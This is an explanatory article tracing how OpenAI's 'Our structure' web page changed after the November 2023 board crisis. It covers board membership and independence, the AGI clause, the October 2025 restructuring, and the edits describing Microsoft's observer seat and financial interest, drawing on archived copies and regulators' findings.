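# How OpenAI's "Our Structure" Page Changed After the November 2023 Board Crisis

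## What the page said before the crisis

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. Since 2019 it has run its business through a for-profit company that the charity controls. The "Our structure" page on its website explains this arrangement, including who sits on the board, whom the directors serve, and what role investors such as Microsoft have. On 17 November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within a week Altman was back and most of the directors had gone. OpenAI then changed parts of the page. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Redefines Relationship With Microsoft On Updated Website* reports that OpenAI made at least one of these changes without announcing it or updating the page's date.

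OpenAI published the page in June 2023, a few months before the crisis, according to Gizmodo's *‘Magic Intelligence in the Sky’*. The page fits OpenAI's efforts at the time to reassure people about its governance, though the link is an inference from the dates. At a US Senate hearing in May, Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was raised as a concern, according to GeekWire's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023). Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left, was claiming that Microsoft in effect controlled the company. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, denied this in an interview and said OpenAI's board was in charge, as Gulf News reported in *Microsoft CEO said OpenAI’s board was steering the ship, contradicting Musk*. Altman gave the senators a numbered list of safeguards, and in June he told Bloomberg that "the board can fire me", a remark Guest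 and Meaker (2023) later recalled in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*.

The page's wording before the crisis survives in quotations that journalists published in November 2023. Fanatical Futurist's *OpenAI’s board will decide when humanity has reached AGI* (2023) has the most quotations and is apparently a reprint of a VentureBeat report, since it contains a spokesperson's remark that Gizmodo credits to VentureBeat. The report came about after Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued on a panel that OpenAI deserved more trust than Meta because a nonprofit owned it. Logan Kilpatrick, who handled OpenAI's relations with outside developers, responded by posting passages from the structure page. A longer quotation appears in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*, written in the days after the firing.

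These quotations show how the page read in November. The evidence for June is indirect but fairly good. *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), an open letter against a later restructuring of OpenAI, quotes Altman's written testimony from May 2023. The testimony shares some phrases with the November quotations, such as "permitted to make and distribute profit". OpenAI probably drafted the page from the testimony, or both from some common text.

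### A charity above a company

The design dates from March 2019. Donors had given OpenAI $130.5 million, according to Hedley and colleagues, but OpenAI expected to need billions for computing power and staff. It therefore created a company, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money and offer employees something like start-up shares (OpenAI, 2019). The original charity, the OpenAI Nonprofit, remained in control.

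OpenAI called the new company "capped-profit" because it limited what anyone could earn from it. Investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could collect up to $1 billion, and any return beyond that belonged to the Nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated the caps investor by investor and expected lower multiples in later rounds.

TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes the structure as of September 2025, with the Nonprofit's board at the top of the chart. The Nonprofit controls the for-profit side through OpenAI GP LLC, which it wholly owns. A separate holding company pools the stakes of the Nonprofit, employees and investors. It is the majority owner of OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit subsidiary, in which Microsoft has a minority stake. OpenAI Global was already the operating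 company in November 2023, when Fanatical Futurist noted that it seemed to have replaced OpenAI LP.

Unlike shareholders in an ordinary company, OpenAI's investors could not vote out the directors, as Confino (2023) explained in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*. The directors' legal duty was to the charity's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Investors and employees also signed agreements that put the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, ahead of their returns, even if they lost their whole stake.

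Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubted that this would hold up easily. In the interview that Fanatical Futurist carried, he pointed out that charities such as the Hershey Trust wholly own their companies, so no minority shareholder can object when mission and profit conflict. OpenAI had such a shareholder in Microsoft. By default, Casey said, the managers would have to put profit first, with wide discretion over how. Microsoft could have waived that protection, but Casey thought this did not sound like how Microsoft negotiates. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI said that all its investors had accepted the Charter's priority, which partly answers his doubt. It is unclear whether Microsoft's later contracts kept that term, because the full operating agreement was not public.

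### The governance provisions

Altman's testimony supplies an order for the provisions. The November quotations show how much of each one appeared on the structure page.

| Provision | Altman's testimony, May 2023 | Structure page, from reports of November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Charity at the top | The Nonprofit is the "principal entity" | The Nonprofit's board governs all of OpenAI (paraphrase) |
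| Control of the company | The Nonprofit has full control of the subsidiary | The Nonprofit has full control, and the subsidiary is "legally bound to pursue the Nonprofit's mission" |
| Directors' duty | Directors serve the mission; the main beneficiary is "humanity, not OpenAI investors" | The company may make a profit, subject to the mission |
| Independence | "the board remains majority independent", and independent directors hold no equity | Paraphrase only: CryptoSlate mentions independent directors and a board whose make-up should ensure independence |
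| Profit caps | Binding legal limits, with the remainder going to the Nonprofit | Microsoft accepted a "capped equity offer" |
| AGI | The Nonprofit governs AGI technologies | The board decides when AGI exists, and Microsoft's licence does not cover it |

OpenAI wrote on the page that Microsoft had agreed from the beginning to "leave AGI technologies and governance for the Nonprofit" and for humanity at large. This implies that Microsoft had no part in running OpenAI, though the quoted words do not mention a board seat. During the crisis, Confino wrote that Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no board seat, and that venture capital firms such as Sequoia Capital had none either.

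Microsoft was not yet a non-voting observer, a person or company that may attend board meetings and see the board's papers but cannot vote. It became one only with the board that followed the crisis. The current version of OpenAI's *Our structure* still uses the term, listing Zico Kolter as a director of the charity and a non-voting observer on the board of the for-profit company.

### The AGI clause

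The provision that drew most attention in November 2023 concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The board would decide when OpenAI had built such a system. Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms covered only technology developed before AGI, so a vote of the Nonprofit's directors could deny Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, access to the AGI system.

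The idea was older than the page. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traced it to July 2019, when OpenAI announced Microsoft's investment and spoke of licensing "pre-AGI technologies". Casey found it unusual to give a board an operational question like whether AGI has been reached, but saw no legal obstacle and said the law generally expects directors to oversee whatever is critical to the mission. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, objected to the whole discussion because, in Hickok's view, arguing about who should declare AGI lends credibility to the claim that AGI is possible.

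A more damaging problem emerged in December 2024, when The Information reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Willison, the agreement recognised AGI only once OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. If the report is right, the structure page left out part of the rule. Readers learned that the board would decide when AGI had been reached, but they could not have known that a profit threshold limited the decision's effect on Microsoft.

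The clause remained in effect after the crisis, and Hedley and colleagues still cited the structure page for it in April 2025. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026, the two companies announced terms under which OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on its technological progress. Willison took this to mean that the clause had ended.

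### Was the board majority independent?

OpenAI calls a director independent if they do not work for the company and hold no equity in it. Just before the firing, three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president and board chairman Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The independent directors made up half the board, not a majority. They were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, director of strategy at a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology.

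The claim had been true when the page appeared. In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, written the day after the firing, Loeber reconstructed the board's membership from archived web pages and the charity's tax filings. The counts below are based on that timeline.

| Date in 2023 | Change | Directors | Employees | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of January | None | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| January | Reid Hoffman leaves | 8 | 3 | 5 |
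| 23 March | Shivon Zilis leaves | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 13 July | Will Hurd leaves | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 17 November | The board removes Altman and Brockman | 4 | 1 | 3 |

In June, outsiders held four of the seven seats. They lost their majority when Hurd, a former congressman, left to concentrate on a presidential campaign and OpenAI appointed no replacement. In the statement announcing Altman's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) repeated that a majority of the board was independent. This had not been true of the six-member board that morning, but it became true again when the dismissal left only three outsiders and Sutskever.

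OpenAI gave the label "independent" to three directors (D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner) and listed Sutskever separately. On a test based on equity alone, an employee without equity would also count towards the majority. Suzy Fulton, a lawyer quoted by Fanatical Futurist, described the safeguard in those terms, as a board on which most members hold no equity. The 2019 rules similarly allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake, and only those without one could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

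Removing a director took a majority of the board, according to *Non-profit motives*, an article from the time of the crisis. With six directors, that meant four votes, and the outsiders had three. They could not have removed Altman without an employee's support. Sutskever, an employee, remained on the board after the vote.

Loeber questioned the directors' independence for different reasons. D'Angelo was developing Poe, a chatbot platform that partly competed with OpenAI. Toner and McCauley both advised the same AI governance organisation, so Loeber thought they would tend to vote together. Loeber was applying a stricter standard than OpenAI's, which concerned jobs and equity. Loeber also wondered why nobody had filled the three empty seats. A commenter under the timeline blamed a stalemate over new appointments, citing newspaper reports.

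OpenAI's website had been unreliable about the board before. Loeber found that a March 2019 blog post named Zilis as a director, while the new homepage, published the same day, still listed Sue Yoon in that role. In autumn 2021, OpenAI removed Holden Karnofsky's name from the website's list of directors without announcing it at the time.

### The firing and the return

On 17 November 2023 the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and was leaving as chief executive. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman then quit. Confino reported that Nadella had learned of the decision about a minute before the public did. Nadella soon offered Altman a job at Microsoft. When Murati tried to bring Altman and Brockman back, the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video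 service Twitch. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated the two men, and Sutskever changed sides. *Artificial General Intelligence*, by enlightenedspectator, dates Altman's reinstatement to 22 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joining Bret Taylor, the chair, and Larry Summers on what OpenAI called the "new initial board".

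## What the archived text shows about the board

The board's membership changed at least eight times between the firing and November 2026, and each time the list of directors on the structure page was out of date until OpenAI edited it. OpenAI usually announced appointments, so most of their dates are easy to find, but dating the edits is harder because it depends on old copies of the page.

### How to date an edit

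Archives such as the Wayback Machine keep dated copies of web pages, called snapshots. A snapshot shows what a page looked like at one moment, but not when its owner last changed it. The owner made the edit sometime between the last snapshot with the old wording and the first with the new. That gap is a day if the archive saves the page daily, but it can be months for other pages.

OpenAI removed Larry Summers's name from the page between 28 October 2025 and 20 March 2026. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete from the first date, quotes the page's list of directors with Summers on it. An independent wiki's copy of the page from the second date does not include him. Summers probably left the board in the same period, since OpenAI had just rewritten the page on 28 October, but the copies don't give the day or the reason.

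When a snapshot is missing, a dated quotation from the page is good evidence for the words it contains, provided the person quoting copied them correctly, but it doesn't show what else was on the page.

A date printed on the page is less useful, because an editor can change a sentence without updating the date, as IBTimes UK reported OpenAI did with its wording about Microsoft. Other people's descriptions of a copy can also mislead. The wiki's summary of the March 2026 copy describes the old capped-profit company, although the text underneath describes the structure that replaced it.

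Images need to be dated separately from text because an archive saves them as different files, sometimes on different days, and may combine them when someone opens the page. A snapshot can therefore show text from one week with a diagram from another. This matters mainly for Microsoft's role, which OpenAI described partly in a diagram.

It is unclear when the structure page first named the directors. Lifeboat Foundation's *These Are The People That Fired OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, a repost of a November 2023 news article, cites a Wayback Machine copy as evidence that OpenAI first posted the names on its website in July 2023. Loeber found earlier lists from 2019 and 2021, so this cannot be true of the whole website, but it may be true of the structure page, which was then a month old. If so, the names went up only after Will Hurd left, and the page never listed the seven-member board on which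 outsiders had a majority.

### From six names to nine

For November 2023, the names come from OpenAI's notice of Altman's dismissal and its announcement of 29 November, the day it made his return official (Fortune, 2023). These statements show who sat on the board but not how OpenAI worded the sentence on the structure page. The evidence for March 2024 is similar. The Digital Insider's *OpenAI announces new board lineup and governance structure* reports the appointments, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024) is a blog's chart of the seven directors.

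A list of the eight directors from July 2024 probably comes from the page itself. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) lists them in its own words, but from D'Angelo onwards the order matches a later version of the page, as does the unusually formal "Retired U.S. Army General Paul M. Nakasone". That later version, which has nine names, survives word for word, quoted in a question on a discussion forum.

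The table counts directors as independent if they did not work for OpenAI, since a list of names cannot show who held equity.

| Date | Directors | Independent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2023, before the firing | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner | 3 of 6 | Dismissal notice by OpenAI |
| 29 November 2023 | Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo | 3 of 3 | Announcement by OpenAI |
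| March 2024 | The same three, with Altman, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Simo | 6 of 7 | The Digital Insider; ChatGPT Is Eating the World |
| 12 July 2024 | The same seven, with Nakasone | 7 of 8 | Goldman, probably following the page |
| After 12 July 2024 and before 28 October 2025 | The same eight, with Kolter | 8 of 9 | Forum quotation of the page |

After the crisis, non-employees held a majority of the board's seats. The initial post-crisis board had no employees because Altman and Brockman had both lost their seats, as Gizmodo noted in December 2023. From March 2024, Altman was the only employee on the board.

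The version that lists nine directors describes the board as "currently comprised of Independent Directors Bret Taylor (Chair), Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo" and six others. Read literally, this makes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, an independent director, which contradicts the company's own definition. OpenAI's notice of Altman's dismissal had listed Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, separately from the independent directors.

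The order of the names suggests a careless edit. After Taylor, the chair, the names run alphabetically from Altman to Summers, followed by Kolter, out of order. Someone apparently inserted Altman's name alphabetically without changing the words that introduced the list, and someone later added Kolter's at the end. The phrasing is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI had relaxed its definition of independence. OpenAI also didn't need to count Altman to have an independent majority, since the other eight directors were all outsiders. Still, readers who relied on the page would have counted nine independent directors when there were at most eight.

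OpenAI had corrected the sentence by 28 October 2025. Obsolete quotes the corrected version, which lists eight independent directors, "as well as CEO Sam Altman", and puts Kolter's name in alphabetical order. It adds Adebayo Ogunlesi and omits Fidji Simo, who had since become OpenAI's chief executive of applications.

### What OpenAI promised and what reached the page

The announcement of 29 November 2023 consisted of two messages to employees, one from Altman and one from Taylor. Taylor promised a larger board whose experience would range "from technology to safety to policy", and a review of the firing overseen by an independent committee of the board. He also promised to improve the governance structure so that users, customers, employees and partners could trust it, but did not say what would change.

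On 8 December, OpenAI added an update to the same post, with a date and Taylor's name, so readers could see what was new. The committee consisted of Taylor and Summers, the two directors who had joined after the firing. D'Angelo, who had taken part in the decision to remove Altman, was not on it. After interviewing several law firms, the committee chose Anjan Sahni and Hallie B. Levin of WilmerHale to conduct the review.

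In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the review was complete. Altman rejoined the board, along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Simo, who then ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. OpenAI called the appointments a first step towards the promised expansion and also announced governance measures.

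The structure page most clearly reflects the promise to expand the board. OpenAI appointed Nakasone, a retired general with cybersecurity experience, on 13 June (OpenAI, 2024), and his name was apparently on the page within a month. The board gained expertise in AI safety later, when it added Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, whom OpenAI described as strengthening its governance in "AI safety and alignment".

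The structure page does not seem to have mentioned the review. The quotations from 2024 are too short to rule it out, but the full text from 2026 contains nothing about WilmerHale, the review or the firing. The page shows a new set of directors without explaining why the old ones left.

Taylor's promise of better governance was so general that it is harder to match to the text. The clearest candidate is the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI (2024) set up on 28 May 2024 to advise the full board on critical safety decisions. Its first members were Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman, and they had 90 days to make recommendations. The structure page mentions the committee, but in wording OpenAI wrote for its October 2025 restructuring, about 17 months after it created the committee. By then Kolter was the chair.

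Other parts of the page survived the change of directors. The AGI clause was still there in July 2024, when Goldman quoted it and pointed out that very different people would now decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The nine-name version still began "OpenAI is governed by the board of the OpenAI Nonprofit". So far as the quotations show, OpenAI replaced the names but left the board's powers unchanged until the restructuring.

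### The rewrite of October 2025

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring and rewrote the page to describe it. The OpenAI Nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The capped-profit subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as consider its shareholders. The new page omits the profit caps and the AGI clause. In place of the caps, the Foundation received ordinary shares amounting to 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. It also received a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

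OpenAI states on the page that the Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace them at any time. But most directors sit on both boards, with the exception of Kolter, the non-voting observer. OpenAI says this overlap is meant to avoid "fragmented governance".

Many of these arrangements were conditions set by the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have gone to court to stop the restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI is dated 27 October, the day before OpenAI rewrote the page. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists that state's conditions, so readers can check which ones OpenAI put on the page and which it left out.

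| Condition on Delaware's list | On the structure page? |
|---|---|
| The Foundation alone appoints the Group's directors, and can remove them | Yes |
| The Group has the same mission as the Foundation | Yes |
| The Group uses the principles of the OpenAI Charter | No |
| On safety and security, the Group's directors consider only the mission | No |
| The Safety and Security Committee stays with the Foundation | Yes |
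| The committee can require safeguards and halt the release of a model | No, only that it provides "governance" over safety practices |
| The committee's chair is not on the Group's board but can observe its meetings | Yes |
| The Foundation has access to the Group's research, models and employees | No |
| Within a year, at least two Foundation directors are not on the Group's board | Yes, as a future change |
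| The attorney general receives advance notice of significant governance changes | No |

The page covers board and committee membership fairly fully, but has much less on what the directors must do and what the committee can stop. The most important omission is probably the rule that the Group's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a follow-up from the campaign behind the 2025 open letter, calls this the most important concession the attorneys general won. The page instead describes a public benefit corporation in general terms, as one that must "consider the broader interests of all stakeholders", so a reader could easily conclude that investors' interests count in safety decisions too.

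The committee has also used its power over releases. Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for information had held up other models. The conditions apply whether or not OpenAI puts them on its website. But to someone using the page to learn how OpenAI controls its technology, the omissions make the Foundation's formal powers look weaker than they are.

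The restructuring also brought in another test of independence. California required most of the Group's directors to be independent, and Obsolete quotes the definition: people who are not employees and who, "in the determination of the PBC Board", have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. OpenAI's older test concerned employment and equity, which are matters of fact. The California test also covers business ties, but it leaves the decision to the board. The page still uses "independent" without defining it, so the word may not mean quite the same thing in the 2025 list as it did in 2023.

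### The copies of 2026

The copy archived on 20 March 2026 lists eight board members: Altman and seven independent directors. The list matches October's except that Summers is no longer on it. A copy from June lists the same eight, and one from 6 November lists eleven.

Three appointments announced over the summer account for the increase. In July the OpenAI Foundation appointed David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY. Both joined the two boards, as *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) also reported. The third appointee, Paul Christiano, led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (Axios, 2026) reported his appointment on 9 September.

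Christiano's appointment is relevant to the only condition that the page describes as a future change. OpenAI wrote there that within a year of the restructuring "a second Foundation director will also transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board. The deadline was 28 October 2026. At the start of September, Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had still not named anyone, and that Vélez and Vince had each joined both boards.

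Axios reported that Christiano was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit, but according to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano became a director of the Foundation and only a non-voting observer on the Group's board. The Foundation is the better authority because it appoints both boards. By its account, Kolter and Christiano are now directors of the Foundation but not of the Group, as Delaware asked, and OpenAI met the deadline about seven weeks early. The Foundation wrote that the appointment "builds on" the October 2025 structure, including the commitments connected with the attorneys general's reviews, but did not say outright that it fulfilled Delaware's condition.

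OpenAI had described a "transition," which suggests that a sitting director would give up a seat on the Group's board. It met the condition by recruiting a new director instead, so nobody had to leave. Delaware's wording allows this because it requires only that two Foundation directors not be on the Group's board.

OpenAI had not updated the rest of the text by 6 November, nine days after the deadline. The page still described having a second director as a future plan and named only Kolter as an observer. OpenAI had also kept the statement that all "current" Foundation directors other than Kolter would serve on the Group's board. That was accurate in October 2025 but became misleading once Christiano's name was on the list. A reader of the November copy could reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that Christiano had a vote on the Group's board and that OpenAI had missed its deadline.

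## What statements and regulators' records show about Microsoft

Before Kolter and Christiano became non-voting observers, Microsoft had one on the OpenAI Nonprofit's board for about seven months after the crisis. OpenAI mentioned Microsoft's observer on the structure page. In December 2023, it also changed how the page's diagram described Microsoft's financial interest. Competition authorities were looking into the partnership in those months, so their findings can be used to check both edits.

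### The observer seat

OpenAI announced in messages to employees on 29 November 2023 that its board would include Microsoft as an observer. Altman said he was "excited" about this and Taylor said he was "pleased", but neither explained what the observer could do. NDTV reported that the role gave Microsoft access to confidential information but no vote on who became a director.

Access to information could be a competition problem in itself, since Microsoft was OpenAI's rival as well as its partner. *Microsoft says it's not an OpenAI shareholder* (Bass and Nylen, 2023) cites Jennifer Rie, an antitrust analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, who thought enforcers might object to Microsoft learning OpenAI's plans even if it had no say in them. Microsoft's executives debated whether to take a seat at all because they feared it would attract regulators' attention, but decided they wanted to monitor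 their investment more closely.

Microsoft was apparently never offered a full board seat. Someone close to OpenAI's leadership told the Financial Times that everyone saw it as "a non-starter", according to Today in the Markets' repost of the newspaper's article, *How Microsoft's multibillion-dollar alliance with OpenAI really works*.

Under its 2019 and 2021 agreements with OpenAI, however, Microsoft could appoint a director to the Nonprofit's board, according to *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the decision that closed an inquiry by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Microsoft held this right for more than three years but never used it, and the agreements of January 2023 left it out. The pre-crisis page therefore looks incomplete, because it describes Microsoft as leaving governance to the Nonprofit from the beginning without mentioning the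 right.

Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft director, sat on OpenAI's board for over three years. The US Federal Trade Commission's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) mentions the overlap and cites news coverage of his departure. Microsoft never used its right of appointment, so Hoffman was presumably not its nominee.

Microsoft gave the observer's role to Dee Templeton, a vice-president whose team managed some of its technical partnerships, including the work with OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Picks Dee Templeton as OpenAI Board Observer* (2024) reported on 5 January that Templeton had already begun attending board meetings. The report relied on one unnamed person, and both companies declined to comment.

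Microsoft gave up the seat by letter on 9 July 2024, with immediate effect. Windows Central's *Microsoft steps back from OpenAI board, will no longer hold observer seat* identifies the writer as Keith Dolliver, Microsoft's deputy general counsel. In the letter, which Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* quotes at length, Microsoft wrote that it had accepted the role while OpenAI was rebuilding its board, had since seen "significant progress", and no longer thought its "limited role as an observer" necessary.

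Alex Haffner, a competition lawyer quoted in ABC News' *Microsoft quits OpenAI board seat*, thought that regulators' interest had heavily influenced Microsoft's decision to leave. That is plausible, given what Microsoft's executives had feared before they took the seat. It also fits OpenAI's change of plans for Apple. Bloomberg had reported a week earlier that OpenAI planned to make the Apple executive Phil Schiller an observer, but after Microsoft left, OpenAI no longer planned to have observers. Microsoft's confidence in the new board would not explain why Apple lost its place too, though OpenAI may have wanted to treat its partners alike.

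When Microsoft lost its place in the boardroom, OpenAI promised its partners and major investors regular meetings instead. FTC staff noted that Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI.

There is little evidence of the structure page's own wording in these months. None of the quotations from November 2023 mentions a board seat. The only dated quotation from the observer period comes from IBTimes UK, around 21 December 2023. In it, OpenAI describes Microsoft as "a non-voting board observer" that "has no control". OpenAI must have added the observer wording after the crisis, but the denial of control could be older.

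The sentence was gone by 6 November 2026, and OpenAI probably removed it no later than October 2025, when it rewrote the page. No dated copy or quotation shows whether OpenAI deleted it within days of Microsoft's resignation or left it up, out of date, for 15 months.

### From "minority owner" to "minority economic interest"

The change to the diagram is easier to date, because journalists noticed it within days. On 8 December 2023 the UK's CMA invited comments on whether the partnership amounted to a merger (*Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*, 2023). The same day, a Microsoft spokesperson said that the company "does not own any portion of OpenAI" and was entitled only to a share of its profits. OpenAI added that the observer gave Microsoft no "governing authority or control".

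Over the weekend of 9–10 December, OpenAI changed Microsoft's label in the diagram from "minority owner" to "minority economic interest". The Financial Times reported the change the following week, and the weekend's date is inferred from the article's references to the UK announcement. The newspaper also noted that the page gave June as the date of its last update. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had changed the wording to clarify Microsoft's position and that the underlying agreement was the same.

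Later in December, Windows Central's *OpenAI sneaks out website update, no longer lists Microsoft as minority owner* called it odd that OpenAI had neither announced the change nor updated the page's date. IBTimes UK followed around 21 December, wrongly reporting that neither company had explained the edit. OpenAI had given the Financial Times a short explanation.

A shareholder owns part of a company and usually has votes, and the value of the shares can rise without limit as the company grows. A right to capped profits is only a claim on earnings up to the cap. People familiar with the deal told the Financial Times that Microsoft could receive up to 49% of the profits of one OpenAI subsidiary.

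In an invented example, two investors each put $10 million into a company that pays out $50 million in profits every year. Investor A buys 40% of the shares. Investor B buys a right to 40% of the profits, up to a total of $50 million.

| | Investor A (shares) | Investor B (capped profits) |
|---|---|---|
| Total received after 2 years | $40 million | $40 million |
| Total received after 10 years | $200 million | $50 million |
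| Proceeds if a buyer then pays $1 billion for the company | $400 million | Nothing |
| Votes in choosing directors | 40% | None |

The two investors receive the same income until the third year, when B reaches the cap. Microsoft was far from that point. FTC staff put its reported cap at $92 billion, while OpenAI's 2024 revenue was about $3.5 billion, according to the CMA. The cap therefore made little practical difference to Microsoft's share of any profits for the time being, and it mattered less than the lack of ordinary voting rights.

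Unlike B, Microsoft had some votes, but the CMA found that they covered only the usual protections for financial investors. OpenAI's operating business was also a limited liability company, which has "members" instead of shareholders, and people commonly call those members owners. The term "minority owner" was therefore imprecise but not absurd, though it was misleading to anyone who took it to mean that Microsoft held ordinary shares.

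### A correction or a response to regulators?

Windows Central wrote that the earlier chart had apparently been wrong and that the FTC's interest had probably led OpenAI to change it.

There is good evidence that the new label was more accurate. The terms dated from January 2023, months before the structure page existed, and people familiar with the deal said then that it gave Microsoft a share of returns up to a cap. The CMA, which obtained the agreements, later confirmed that Microsoft's returns were capped and its votes limited. OpenAI's statement that the agreement had not changed is consistent with this evidence.

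The suspicion that OpenAI was responding to regulators comes from when and how it made the edit. OpenAI had apparently left "minority owner" in place since June. It replaced the label within two days of the UK announcement, just after Microsoft had publicly denied owning any of OpenAI, a denial the old diagram contradicted. OpenAI also didn't date the edit, although it dated its 8 December update to the board announcement.

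However, the timing fits both explanations. An inquiry into who controls a company gives its lawyers good reason to reread what its website says on the subject. Whether they found a real mistake or an accurate description that had become inconvenient, the edit would follow soon after the inquiry began. The accuracy of the new label also does not show why OpenAI adopted it that weekend. An internal email asking for the change might, but neither the press reports nor the regulators' published findings contain one. Most likely, the inquiry prompted OpenAI to correct an imprecise label that it would otherwise have left alone.

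### What the authorities concluded

None of the authorities relied on the diagram's wording, and the observer seat played a small part in their conclusions.

UK merger law recognises three levels of control. An investor with "material influence" can affect a company's policy, one with "de facto control" can determine it, and one with a controlling interest has outright legal control. Neither of the first two requires a majority of the shares, and the CMA looks at "the substance rather than the legal form". Changing "owner" to "economic interest" could therefore do little to help Microsoft in Britain.

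The CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, which was too long ago to review. It could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control. On 5 March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had not, though it found "a high degree of material influence" arising from Microsoft's money, its computing power and its licence to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft had supported Altman's return and had been consulted, through Altman, on the new directors, but the CMA judged that Microsoft had not driven those events.

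The CMA discussed the observer seat mainly to cite its loss as a sign that Microsoft's influence had limits. It saw the same sign in new outside investment and a larger board on which only Altman worked for OpenAI. It gave more weight to changes announced in January 2025, which let OpenAI buy more of its computing power from companies other than Microsoft.

Because the CMA judged the partnership in its current form, changes made during the inquiry counted in the companies' favour. *Open and shut?*, an analysis by the law firm Macfarlanes, suggests that the companies may have made some of these changes in response to the inquiry. The BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe* reported that Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, warned against reading the outcome as "a clean bill of health" on competition.

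The decision also helps to assess the structure page's claim that Microsoft had no control. On 20 December 2023, about when IBTimes UK quoted that wording, OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence. By September 2024 its account had changed. It described Microsoft's position in relation to "five critical inputs" and gave examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage, most of which the CMA redacted in the published decision. Microsoft accepted that it had material influence. The page's statement was therefore correct by the CMA's standard of control, but it did not show how much influence Microsoft had.

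The European Commission concluded that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI. Competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager announced this in a speech on 28 June 2024, reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2024). She listed Microsoft's observer seat among the events that had led the Commission to look into the relationship, although a Commission spokesperson had told Bass and Nylen that it had already been following the partnership before the crisis. The Commission continued to examine whether exclusive terms between the companies harmed competitors. Microsoft gave up its seat 11 days after the speech, when the EU merger question was closed but the British and American inquiries were still open.

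Germany's competition authority made its decision in November 2023, before OpenAI edited the diagram. It found that the investment gave Microsoft a "material competitive influence", but did not open a merger review because OpenAI had too little business in Germany.

In the United States, Microsoft had not reported its investment for merger review. According to Bass and Nylen's source, the investment did not count as control under US law, and acquisitions of non-corporate entities such as OpenAI did not have to be reported. The FTC began a study of AI partnerships in January 2024, and its staff published their findings a year later without assessing whether anyone had broken the law. The staff cited Microsoft's observer seat as an example when discussing how board positions can bring control.

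The staff also wrote, more than a year after the edit, that they knew of no public disclosure about "the nature of Microsoft's ownership in OpenAI". They cited the structure page in the same section, in a footnote about the profit cap, but the new label did not settle for them what Microsoft owned. Journalists were not consistent either. In July 2024 Windows Central, which had reported the edit, called Microsoft "a significant shareholder".

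### Microsoft as a shareholder

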